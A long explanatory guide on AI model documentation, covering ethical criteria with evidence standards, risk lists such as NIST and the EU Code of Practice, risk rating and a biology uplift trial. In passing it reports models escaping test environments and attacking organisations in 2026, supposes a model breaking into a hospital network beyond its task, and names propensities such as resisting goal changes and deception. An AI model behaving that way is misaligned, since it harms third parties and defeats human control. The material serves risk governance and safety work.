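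The criteria should cover information that readers can act on. These readers include a downstream developer deciding which languages to support, an official deciding whether to ask for more information, and someone who finds their own address in a chatbot's answer. A statement that the company is committed to responsible innovation is of little use to them. How long the provider will keep fixing security problems is a good criterion because a customer can plan around the date, but only one of the 26 guidelines, ALTAI, includes it.

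*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) merges fields that differ only in name, which are easy to spot. Repetition is harder to spot among ethical terms. "Bias" might mean that a model assumes nurses are women, or that it makes more mistakes in Swahili. Reuel and colleagues treat these as separate categories, and a document should too, because they need different tests. A document could reasonably combine the separate requirements for privacy measures, consent and deletion in the list of 43, since the same people care about all three.

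Most readers probably won't get through more than about a dozen criteria. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) reports that Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university, based its model cards on the twelve topics of Puhlfürß and colleagues. For each model, Fontys wrote a full card with twelve sections and a much shorter one covering points such as where the data goes and what the model can't do reliably.

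### Fairness across languages and groups

The value here is that a model should work equally well for everyone and treat people alike whatever group they belong to. It leads to two questions:

- How much does the model's accuracy differ between the languages that the provider advertises?
- Do its answers change when only the person's group changes?

For languages, acceptable evidence is the same test in each language, with translations that native speakers have checked. For groups, it is a large set of paired prompts that differ only in the detail being tested, such as a name or a career gap.

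UNESCO's form also requires the provider to state what it means by fair. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women applying for a job are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants gives qualified men and women the same chance, but it selects a larger share of the men. It meets the definition of fairness called equal opportunity but not demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates.

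The choice of prompts matters just as much. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 short texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They measured how often the texts contained stereotyped keywords and recorded the rate for whichever group had the highest. That rate was 4% for HR memos, 6.5% for descriptions of job applicants, 13% for notes on workplace incidents and 23% for stories.

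With a limit of 5%, the model would have passed a test that used only memos and failed one that used only stories. Rerunning the same prompts with different random seeds also changed the rate, which ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. Good evidence therefore covers several kinds of task and includes the worst result as well as the average. Vladimirova and colleagues also want providers to report refusals for each group, because a model that refuses to discuss one religion more often than another treats people unequally even if everything it writes is harmless.

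A weak answer would be: "The model may reflect biases in its training data." Reuel and colleagues score reports from 0 to 3, and a vague mention like this gets 1. A bare benchmark score with little explanation gets 2. A strong answer, with invented figures, might read:

> We gave the model the same 1,000 exam questions in three languages, and native speakers checked the translations. It answered 84% correctly in English, 81% in German and 62% in Swahili. We also showed it 2,000 pairs of English CVs that differed only in a two-year career gap, and varied which CV came first. It chose the CV without the gap in 61% of pairs, chose the other in 37% and refused to choose in 2%. We advise against using it to rank applicants, or to answer medical or legal questions in Swahili. We have not tested CVs in other languages.

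With 1,000 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about 3 points, so German speakers needn't worry much. The Swahili result is far outside that range, and a developer in Kenya would know to look for another model or run further tests.

### Privacy of people in the training data

Most people whose personal details are in the training data never agreed to their inclusion and may never use the model. The document should cover whether users can extract those details from the model and what the people concerned can do about it.

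The evidence should come from trying to extract personal details from the model. A tester gives the model the words that precede a phone number in the training data and checks whether it continues with the right number. UNESCO describes another attack, in which someone works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Revealing this can be harmful by itself, for example if the data came from a clinic. The provider should name the attacks it tried but not publish the details it extracted.

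"We process data in accordance with applicable law" is a weak answer, although Puhlfürß and colleagues mention a card that offered something similar. It doesn't tell anyone whether their own details are at risk. A stronger one might be:

> Our training data came partly from web pages with names, addresses and phone numbers. A filter deleted most pages that contained private contact details. To test the filter, we took 10,000 passages with phone numbers from the unfiltered data and gave the model the 50 words before each number. The model reproduced 12 numbers exactly. We tried each passage once, so a determined attacker might find more. Anyone can ask us, through a form on our website, to block their details from the model's answers and leave them out of our next training run. We cannot remove those details from the current model.

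A company's lawyers may want to delete an admission like the one in the last sentence, but someone deciding whether to complain to a regulator needs it.

### User autonomy

Autonomy means that people make their own decisions and know what they are dealing with. Puhlfürß and colleagues found their three requirements on it only in the guidelines, and in none of the three templates. One reason may be that much of it depends on the product, such as whether an app labels its chatbot as an AI. The provider can still answer two questions about the model:

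- Does it admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks?
- Does it help people decide without pushing them towards one option or making them dependent on it?

Staged conversations can provide evidence on both if people grade them using published instructions. The provider should repeat the test with the model playing a human-sounding character, because downstream developers often give their products one.

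"The model is designed to support human judgement, not replace it" is a weak answer because it describes only an intention. This one is much better:

> We staged 600 conversations about money, health and relationships. The model always admitted to being an AI under its normal settings, but claimed to be human in 7% of conversations when we told it to play a human character. It pressed the user towards one option without mentioning reasonable alternatives in 9% of conversations, and discouraged the user from talking to other people in 1%. Two people graded each conversation and agreed on 88% of them. No conversation had more than 30 messages, so we do not know whether users become attached to the model over months.

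Measuring over-reliance requires an experiment with real users. Participants might solve problems alone and then with help from a model that is sometimes wrong. If 70% get a problem right alone but only 50% do after seeing a wrong answer from the model, the model has misled many of them. The provider can then add a warning and test whether the figure improves. This is a much better answer than ALTAI requires, since a company that has only added a disclaimer could truthfully say it has a procedure against over-reliance. A small developer may be unable to afford such an experiment, in which case it should write "not tested".

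### Recording a trade-off

Ethical criteria can conflict. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wants developers to acknowledge such conflicts openly, and to explain and document their choice. UNESCO suggests settling conflicts by proportionality, which means a measure should suit a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary.

The privacy filter in the example above could conflict with fairness between languages. There is far less Swahili than English text online, and suppose that much of it is on local notice pages full of phone numbers. Deleting those pages protects the people listed on them but leaves the model with less Swahili to learn from. The provider could compare three options (again with invented figures):

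| Option | Phone numbers reproduced, out of 10,000 | Correct answers in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60 | 69% |
| Delete the whole page | 12 | 62% |
| Hide the contact details and keep the page | 15 | 68% |

On these figures, hiding the details looks best. Accuracy in Swahili is 6 points higher, and the model leaks only three more phone numbers, a difference small enough to be chance. But the provider may have had a good reason to delete the pages. For instance, phone numbers are only one kind of personal detail, and someone might still recognise a person from the rest of the page.

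The provider should document the options, the measurements, the choice and the reason for it. It should also state who loses out, in this case Swahili speakers, and what would make it reconsider, such as a better filter. Training a large model three times would cost far too much, so the provider would have to compare the options on small trial models. It should disclose this, because the effects may differ at full size.

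Some ethical criteria can't be traded off against others. UNESCO says any limits on human rights must have a lawful basis, and a provider can't give up legally required privacy protections to improve a model's performance in Swahili.

Vladimirova and colleagues point out that efforts to reduce biased content can make a model refuse more requests, a conflict that a single fairness score would hide. They propose a "Fairness Card", a template with eight fields. In one field, the developer describes mitigations, the new problems they cause and how it measured the trade-offs.

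### Whether ethics sections are bound to be empty

Published cards give critics good reason to expect that more ethical criteria will only produce more empty statements. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that developers mostly acknowledged risks superficially, with notes and disclaimers, and suspect that some developers see model cards merely as marketing. Empty statements are also getting easier to write. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to write the ethics section. If the risks are unknown, the model is instructed to "note that they were considered", which it could do even if nobody had considered them.

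Asking specific questions and requiring evidence is a fairly good remedy for vague entries. A provider can write "We are committed to fairness" under "Ethical Considerations", but that doesn't answer how many questions the model gets right in Swahili. A provider without the evidence would have to leave the field empty or write "not tested", and readers would notice either one.

Vladimirova and colleagues discuss a more serious version of the objection, that a standard form encourages box-ticking and makes contested judgements look objective. They reply that their card standardises what developers disclose but leaves the definition of fairness open, so readers can see the choices and disagree with them. They admit that a developer could still pick flattering prompts. Their experiment shows how easy this would be. A company that reported only the HR memos could publish a figure of 4% that was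 detailed and accurate but misleading.

Better questions also don't give a company a reason to answer them well. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations are often run only if they help adoption, affect business results or are legally required. Specific questions should therefore work well on providers who write vaguely out of habit, but less well on those with something to hide. For providers with something to hide, it would help more if a customer or regulator chose some of the test prompts and the provider had to publish the results for all of them.

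## Choosing which risk types to cover

A document needs both risk types (what may go wrong) and ethical criteria (what people value), because the two don't correspond one to one. Privacy alone covers several risk types. The model might leak personal details from its training data, help a stalker find someone's address, or guess from a person's questions that they are ill.

A writer who starts only from values like fairness, privacy and autonomy can also miss whole categories of harm, such as a model helping someone make nerve gas. And a model can fall short on a criterion without harming anyone. For example, a model that can't explain its answers causes harm only when someone relies on a wrong answer and has no way to notice the error.

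Published risk lists often mix criteria with risks. For example, *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) lists "Explainability & Transparency" as one of nine risk categories. A writer can check an entry by trying to finish the sentence "Someone suffers because the model...". If they can't, the entry belongs with the criteria.

### Four lists to start from

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest list, compiled from other people's lists. It sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from leaks of personal data to the welfare of AI systems. The 2025 version has 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and by March 2026 the total had reached 1,725 risks from 74 documents (Slattery and colleagues, 2026). The repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or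 after release.

The repository is most useful for finding risk types that another list has missed. The 2025 documents covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covered more than 19. Only 17% mentioned unequal performance across groups, and only 5% mentioned risks from interactions between AI systems.

These percentages reflect what researchers write about, which may have little to do with how likely or serious a risk is. Slattery and colleagues warn that including a risk doesn't mean they endorse it. They also left out lists for single sectors such as healthcare. Copyright has no subdomain of its own.

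NIST, the US standards agency, has a much shorter list for generative AI. The Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks. Four concern harmful output: confident false statements, violent or hateful content, obscene or abusive images, and copies of protected works. Three concern weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The other five are loss of privacy, bias, environmental damage, unhealthy reliance on AI, and untraceable third-party components.

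NIST deliberately left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so its list has no entry for loss of control. This omission was easier to defend in July 2024 than after the summer of 2026, when several models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. NIST also reported that models at the time gave little more help than a search engine in planning biological attacks. A provider should test its own model rather than copy that finding.

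Slattery and colleagues credit NIST with covering 10 of their 24 subdomains, which looks a little low. They don't count performance gaps between languages, which NIST includes under bias, or attacks on the AI system itself, which NIST includes under information security. One person did all the coding for the repository, so a few such errors are unsurprising.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, write mainly for developers of the largest models. Their guide, from the University of California, Berkeley, covers effects on individuals, groups and society. It then names six factors that could make harm severe:

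- correlated bias and discrimination
- damage to public trust or democratic processes
- correlated failures of reliability
- misuse with a high impact, for example to make weapons
- the ability to manipulate or deceive people
- loss of understanding and control of the system

"Correlated" means that the same fault appears in many places. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified people with a career gap. If three employers use unrelated tools with that error rate, all three will wrongly reject about 1 such applicant in 2,000 (0.08^3). If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, the figure is 8 in 100. A provider that checked each employer separately would not see this difference.

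Sherman and Eisenberg, who worked at the AI governance company Credo AI, wrote for corporate buyers and regulators. Their nine risk categories are explainability, misuse, compliance, environmental and societal impact, fairness, long-term and existential risk, performance, privacy, and security. Their template opens with a summary of the main risks and a description of the system. A table then shows which categories apply and whether the developer has done anything about each one. The template then covers specific risk scenarios, test results, and the laws and standards that the system meets. Sherman and Eisenberg used public information to fill in the template for five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot.

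The table is quick to read, but the mitigation column is easy to misread. A tick there means only that the developer did something beyond training the model purely for performance, not that the measure works. Sherman and Eisenberg favoured scenarios that had recently attracted public attention, which suits buyers but may leave out a serious risk that nobody has written about.

| List | Size | Best use | Main weakness |
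|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | 24 subdomains, over 1,700 risks | Finding omissions | Gives no idea which risks matter most |
| NIST | 12 risks | A short working list for generative AI | No entry for loss of control |
| Barrett and colleagues | 6 factors for severe harm | Large-scale harm from advanced models | Factors too broad to test as they stand |
| Sherman and Eisenberg | 9 categories | A summary for buyers | No category for false information or over-reliance |

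### The two layers of the Code of Practice

Providers of systemic-risk models that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have less freedom to choose. The European Commission sets out the procedure in the Code's chapter on safety and security:

1. The provider lists risks that could come from the model and might be systemic. It uses general research, information about similar models, incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office.
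2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds four risks that the Code names, even if it would not have chosen them itself.
5. It writes scenarios of how each risk on the final list could lead to harm.

The initial list has to draw on five broad types of harm: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. Examples in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of this part of the Code, include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to mental health, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, and sexual images of children.

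The third step can rule out most of these risks. A systemic risk has to meet the Act's three conditions, including that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The Code adds six features that count in favour of treating a risk as systemic but aren't required: the risk grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops faster than anyone can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people to do disproportionate damage.

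The four risks that a provider must always assess are:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example by finding flaws in software automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

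A provider must analyze each of these risks even if its model seems too weak to pose it, but the Code allows less scrutiny and a shorter write-up where the risk is lower.

### Where a risk comes from

The Code sorts the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as writing working attack code or planning over a long period. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as inventing facts or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are mostly the conditions of its release and use, including what tools it has, how many people use it, and how closely people supervise it.

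Serious harm often requires a dangerous capability, a harmful tendency, and a deployment that lets the model act on them. Suppose a model can find and exploit software flaws and tends to pursue tasks without regard for the law. If a customer gives it internet access and lets it run overnight, it might break into a hospital's network to finish an unrelated job. Without internet access it couldn't do this itself, though it could still advise a human attacker.

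A document should therefore name the sources of each risk, so that readers can tell when an entry is out of date. Connecting the model to a payment system changes its affordances, and fine-tuning may change its propensities. A downstream developer often controls both, but can't know that a new tool raises a risk unless the provider has explained that the risk was low only because the model lacked that tool.

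The Code lists discriminatory bias as a propensity and the number of users as an affordance. A signatory that follows the procedure properly will therefore come across bias, even if it later decides that discrimination isn't a systemic risk.

### Catastrophic risk in California

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of very large damage in a single incident with one of three causes: help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out largely without human supervision, or escape from human control. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the final figure.

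SB 53's three causes resemble three of the Code's four risks, but none corresponds to harmful manipulation. The two also treat cyberattacks differently. If a criminal gang closely directed a model as it attacked a power grid, the attack would fit the Code's definition of cyber offence but probably not SB 53's, because the gang would be supervising the model.

The full text from AGORA has three exclusions. The first is for information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This is sensible, since a provider should not have to treat facts found in any chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk. But the exclusion should not cover a model that combines scattered facts into a plan and corrects the user's mistakes, because no public source offers that in a similar form. The other two exclusions are for lawful activity by the federal government,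 and for harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The "single incident" condition also excludes harm that accumulates across many smaller incidents. A popular model that gave slightly wrong medical advice could contribute to hundreds of deaths over a year without any one incident reaching the threshold. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". A provider that covered only the risks in SB 53 would give most readers of its model card little useful information.

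### The dispute over rights in the Code

Civil society groups argued over the same question when the EU's Code was in draft. The third draft, from March 2025, made only the four risks compulsory and put harms to fundamental rights on a list for providers to consider. Discrimination had been on the compulsory list until then, according to *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* in Tech Policy Press.

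The change angered several groups that had taken part in the drafting. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, objected to making protection against rights abuses voluntary. Its concerns included sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent. CAIDP, an AI policy group, complained that the draft also downgraded privacy and threats to democratic processes.

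The digital rights organisation CDT made the main legal argument in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that Recital 110 in the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. CDT argued that the Code's drafters had read the law too narrowly by counting a risk as systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it.

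The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code. In a statement with the final version, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter mentioned difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". They said the core of the Act's definition of systemic risk is its link to the most advanced capabilities, and they wanted the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to those capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They didn't mention discrimination, but their reasoning would exclude most of it, because much weaker models discriminate too.

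Objections from the providers' side were more about effort. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that parts of the draft went beyond the Act and would use up "finite risk management resources" without a clear benefit.

The drafters' position fits the wording of the law better. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Bias isn't specific to frontier models, since the small Qwen model also wrote stereotyped stories about Christians and Muslims.

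The recital still suggests that legislators expected some discrimination to qualify, and some plausibly could. An employer might let a very capable model run its recruitment from the advertisement to the job offer, which it would never trust a weaker model to do. The bias might be no stronger than in an older model, but it would affect far more decisions, with fewer people checking them. The drafters listed capabilities that could seriously infringe fundamental rights as a source of systemic risk.

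The argument about resources is weak against testing for bias. Running 2,000 pairs of CVs through a model at 1,500 tokens a pair takes 3 million tokens, which cost $30 at $10 per million. The staff time to design a good test costs much more, but probably far less than a serious study of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The argument is stronger against vague duties, such as assessing a model's effect on "society as a whole", because a provider could spend months on them without knowing when it had done enough.

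The final Code, from July 2025, is a partial compromise. Providers must now draw on the rights harms when they make their initial list. But a provider that decides discrimination isn't systemic has no duty under the safety chapter to analyse it further. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS called the result "more balanced" than the drafts but still thought private interests had come first.

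A legal definition of systemic risk is a poor guide to which harms are serious. A small image model that anyone can download may produce sexual images of children, a terrible harm that doesn't depend on frontier capabilities. The critics' list is therefore better for a document that customers and the public will read, whatever the Code requires for the regulator's copy.

### A procedure for choosing

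A provider can make its own list in four steps.

1. **Start from a broad list.** The 24 subdomains of the MIT repository are a good base. The provider should add copyright and supply-chain problems from NIST's list, the examples in the Code, and recent incidents with similar models. It should also mark the risks that the law requires it to assess, because those have to stay.
2. **Remove what the model cannot cause.** For each risk, the writer traces the steps from something the model does to someone getting hurt. If one step is impossible under any foreseeable conditions of use, the risk can go. Risks that belong to the whole industry, such as a race between developers, can go into a company-wide report.
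3. **Add what the users and modalities bring.** Modalities are the kinds of input and output, such as text, speech and images. Children, patients and people in a crisis face different harms from office workers, and a microphone creates problems that a keyboard doesn't.
4. **Record every exclusion.** The entry should give the reason, the evidence, who decided, and what would make the provider reconsider.

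Documentation should cover a risk even when one of the common reasons for leaving it out applies: the developer doesn't intend the model for that use, filters block the risk, or the developer can't measure it. Sherman and Eisenberg are right that scenarios should cover any use of a system, not just the intended ones. If filters block a risk, the document should describe them, since the risk would return if they failed. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to keep track of important risks that they can't yet measure, and the document can state that no good test exists.

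More than one person should choose which risk types to cover. Sherman and Eisenberg recommend including people with different views of risk, who needn't all be technical experts. For example, an engineer may first think of someone hacking the model, while a social worker may first think of someone using it to control a partner.

### Applying it to a voice assistant

Suppose a company has built a voice assistant for phones and smart speakers. The model listens and answers in English, German and Spanish. It can send messages, phone businesses and order goods, but it can't produce images or run code. Families use it, and so do older people who live alone. Training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's threshold, and neither the Code's four risks nor SB 53's definition is compulsory. Part of the company's record might look like this,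 with invented results:

| Risk type | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images without consent | Exclude | The model produces only speech and commands to other apps. Review if it gains image output. |
| Help with cyberattacks | Exclude | With safeguards off, it solved none of 60 beginner exercises in finding software flaws. Review with each new version. |
| Competition between developers | Exclude | This concerns the industry. The company's annual report covers it. |
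| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Keep | With safeguards off, it answered some dangerous questions correctly. |
| False information | Keep | Listeners hear one answer, usually without sources, and can't easily go back over it. |
| Acting without permission | Keep | It can spend money and contact people. |
| Unequal performance across groups | Keep, and widen | It may misunderstand regional accents, children and people who stammer. |
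| Imitating a real person's voice | Add | A fraudster could use it to phone a relative and ask for money. |
| Recording bystanders | Add | Visitors to a home never agreed to the microphone. |
| Guessing health, age or mood from a voice | Add | Speech carries personal information that text does not. |
| Emotional dependence | Add | Some users live alone and may talk to it for hours. |

A hurried writer would probably get the weapons entry wrong. The model behind a kitchen speaker can read out weapons instructions as well as a chatbot can print them, even though the speaker seems an unlikely tool for a terrorist. The company can exclude image abuse because the speaker doesn't produce images, but it can't exclude dangerous advice on that ground. Sexual speech involving children would need its own entry.

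NIST's definitions help with the additions, since they mention biometric data, differences between languages and "emotional entanglement". The MIT repository's classification by intent also helps. Slattery and colleagues found that sources most often describe privacy harm as something an AI system causes by accident, such as a leak. Asking how someone could cause such harm on purpose leads to a different case, in which an abusive partner uses the speaker to listen in or go through old requests. The company might well have missed this case, because both people are legitimate users and the model is working as intended.

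The entry on cyberattacks would look much less convincing without its reason, because "not applicable" alone could mean that the company had tested the model thoroughly or that nobody had thought about the risk. Since the entry records the 60 exercises, a security researcher can object that they were too few or that the testers gave up too early. A downstream developer who wants to connect the model to a tool that runs code can also see that the company never tested that combination.

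## Rating each risk and stating the evidence

The voice-assistant company now has a list of risks that includes both misheard accents and help with chemical weapons. Next, it needs to rate each risk by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The document should also give the evidence behind each rating, since a downstream developer can do very little with "medium risk" alone.

### Severity and likelihood

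One of the more detailed methods is in the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. (The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU.) HUDERIA uses four variables:

- scale: how serious the harm is for those who suffer it
- scope: how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and for how long it lasts
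- reversibility: how far anyone can restore those people to their earlier situation, and with how much effort
- probability: how likely the harm is

The first three together make up severity. Most readers will take "scale" to mean the number of people, so a document that borrows these terms should define them or replace "scale" with "gravity".

Suppose a chatbot answers health questions. If it recommends a useless vitamin to someone with a cold, the person loses a few euros, but if it tells someone with chest pains to lie down and rest, the person may die. Most risk lists would put both errors under "false information", but the provider should rate them separately because one rating can't cover both.

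The Council of Europe also wants assessors to work out who would suffer most and which groups have the highest exposure, meaning the share of the group that the harm reaches. An average across all users can hide one group's high exposure. If bad advice harms 1,000 of 10 million users, the average exposure is 1 in 10,000. But if 400 of the people harmed are among 200,000 pregnant users, the exposure for pregnant users is 1 in 500.

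HUDERIA does not specify how to combine the variables. A common method is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This gives a very unlikely death (5 × 1) the same rating as a near-certain nuisance (1 × 5), which few people would accept. A provider can avoid this with a rule, such as rating any plausible risk of death at least "high". Whatever the method, the document should give the separate scores as well as the result, so that readers can weigh them differently.

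HUDERIA is for AI systems in a known setting, but the provider of a general-purpose model can usually judge gravity and reversibility for the main foreseeable uses. Scope and probability are harder to judge unless the provider runs the product itself.

### A worked example: health advice

Suppose a provider runs its own chatbot, which has 10 million conversations about health each month. Testers give the model 1,000 health questions, and doctors judge 5 of the answers harmful. A separate study finds that people act on 2% of harmful answers. With no further safeguards, the estimate is:

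10,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 1,000 harmful events a month

Another 1,000 questions might have produced three or nine harmful answers instead of five. The standard way to allow for this variation is a 95% confidence interval. For five harmful answers in 1,000, the interval is about 0.16% to 1.16%. Using those two rates in the same calculation gives roughly 300 to 2,300 harmful events a month.

To repeat the sum, and to judge whether to believe it, a reader needs the following:

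| Input | Figure | What the document has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 10 million a month | Which month, and how the provider identifies a health conversation |
| Harmful answers | 5 of 1,000 | The model version and settings, the source of the questions, the definition of "harmful", and who graded the answers |
| Harmful answers that people act on | 2% | The study behind the figure and how many people took part |
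| Range | 300 to 2,300 | The confidence level, the method, and which inputs the range covers |

This range covers only the sampling error in the test, and the other inputs could easily matter more. If people act on 1% or 4% of harmful answers, the central estimate becomes 500 or 2,000. The doctors may also have made mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 500, about two of the five "harmful" answers were safe.

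The estimate also mixes units, which is harder to notice. The test measured the rate of harmful answers, but the provider multiplied that rate by the number of conversations. If a typical conversation contains three answers, each with the same risk, the estimate should be closer to 3,000 events. A reader can catch this error only if the document states both units.

The total also mixes minor harms with deadly ones. Suppose one of the five harmful answers recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine. A rate of one in 1,000 gives a central estimate of 200 such answers a month, with a range of about 5 to 1,100. The provider therefore knows least about the most serious harm, and would do better to run a separate, larger test on medicines than to divide the existing results further.

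A perfect score also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. A model with a failure rate of 1% would get through 300 tests without a harmful answer about 5% of the time (0.99^300), so by the usual 95% standard, a perfect score on 300 tests rules out only rates above about 1%. At 1%, the chatbot would cause 2,000 harmful events a month, twice the estimate for the model that failed five times. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect score is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

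Whether 1,000 events a month is acceptable depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot. The Council of Europe suggests looking at the risk that AI adds to the existing situation. If the same people would otherwise use a search engine and come to harm 1,500 times a month, the chatbot is an improvement. A provider that relies on this argument should show how it got the 1,500, because it is easy to assume the alternative is more harmful than it is.

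### Benchmarks and expert testing

The health estimate is possible because harmful answers are common enough to count. Nobody can estimate the chance of a biological attack by sampling conversations, so for such risks providers rely on indirect evidence of what the model could help someone do.

Benchmarks are the easiest kind of evidence to produce, because anyone can rerun them on the next model and compare the scores. The Joint Research Centre expects Vanschoren's study of them to inform how the EU applies the AI Act. But a benchmark covers only the questions in it, and someone still has to connect the score to a harm. A score of 60% on virology questions doesn't mean that an attack is 60% likely, or even that it is more likely than with a model that scores 40%.

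Experts who attack the model by hand can follow up on an odd answer and find failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. The Code of Practice requires some open-ended testing for this reason. But expert attacks don't produce a usable rate. If a red team gets 20 harmful answers in 100 attempts, ordinary users won't necessarily get them in 20% of conversations, because the red team was trying to get them. A document should report such results separately from tests on typical questions, and state how long the experts worked and what access they had.

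The documentation should also identify who paid the outside evaluators. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring these evaluators, which it discussed with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in both the subject and the testing, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. A biologist who earns most of their income from one AI company might meet the expertise requirement but not the independence requirement.

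### A trial with 153 novices

Human trials come closest to measuring a model's real-world effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The chatbots ran without their usual safety classifiers, and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

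Four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. These are too few successes to show that chatbots don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. The results are compatible with chatbots cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

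The partial results suggest that the chatbots helped a little. The chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and almost every intermediate step was reached by more of its members. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

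A provider can't use this trial to show that a model from late 2026 is safe. The participants had access to models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and today's models are far more capable. People have also had another year to learn how to use chatbots. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. For instance, two-fifths of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, although a picture of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about.

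The trial may also overstate the danger in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did each step as a separate exercise, while a real attacker would have to get the materials and join the steps together.

The trial is still useful to someone writing a risk entry in 2026. Its baseline for what novices can do without AI goes out of date much more slowly than its chatbot result. The trial is also a good reason to distrust a rating based only on benchmarks. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong. The mid-2025 models did very well on such benchmarks, but most of the people using them still couldn't finish the work.

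### From analysis to acceptance under the Code

The Code of Practice sets out how a provider of a systemic-risk model goes from evidence like this to a decision. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the safety chapter, the provider first gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as incident records and expert interviews. It tests the model, works out how each harm could happen, and estimates its probability and severity. After release, it keeps monitoring the model, for example through user feedback and incident reports.

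The Code accepts an estimate in the form of a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages combined with a range of damage in euros. This standard is easy to meet, but requiring any estimate is progress. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies typically only compare test results with capability thresholds and don't estimate the actual risk.

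The provider also has to define tiers for each risk. The tiers must describe what a model can do and be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, one tier might be "breaks into a small, poorly defended network in at least half of attempts", and the next might be the same for a well-defended network. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can use different criteria, unless it is one of the four compulsory risks. Tiers would suit bad health advice poorly, because the harm depends much more on the model's reliability and its number of users than on its most advanced abilities. If the provider considered this risk systemic, it could instead set a maximum number of harmful events a month.

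The provider then has to add a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements, and safeguards that fail. If the tier starts when a model succeeds in 50% of break-in attempts, a cautious provider might treat the model as having reached it at 35%. The document should give both figures and explain the gap.

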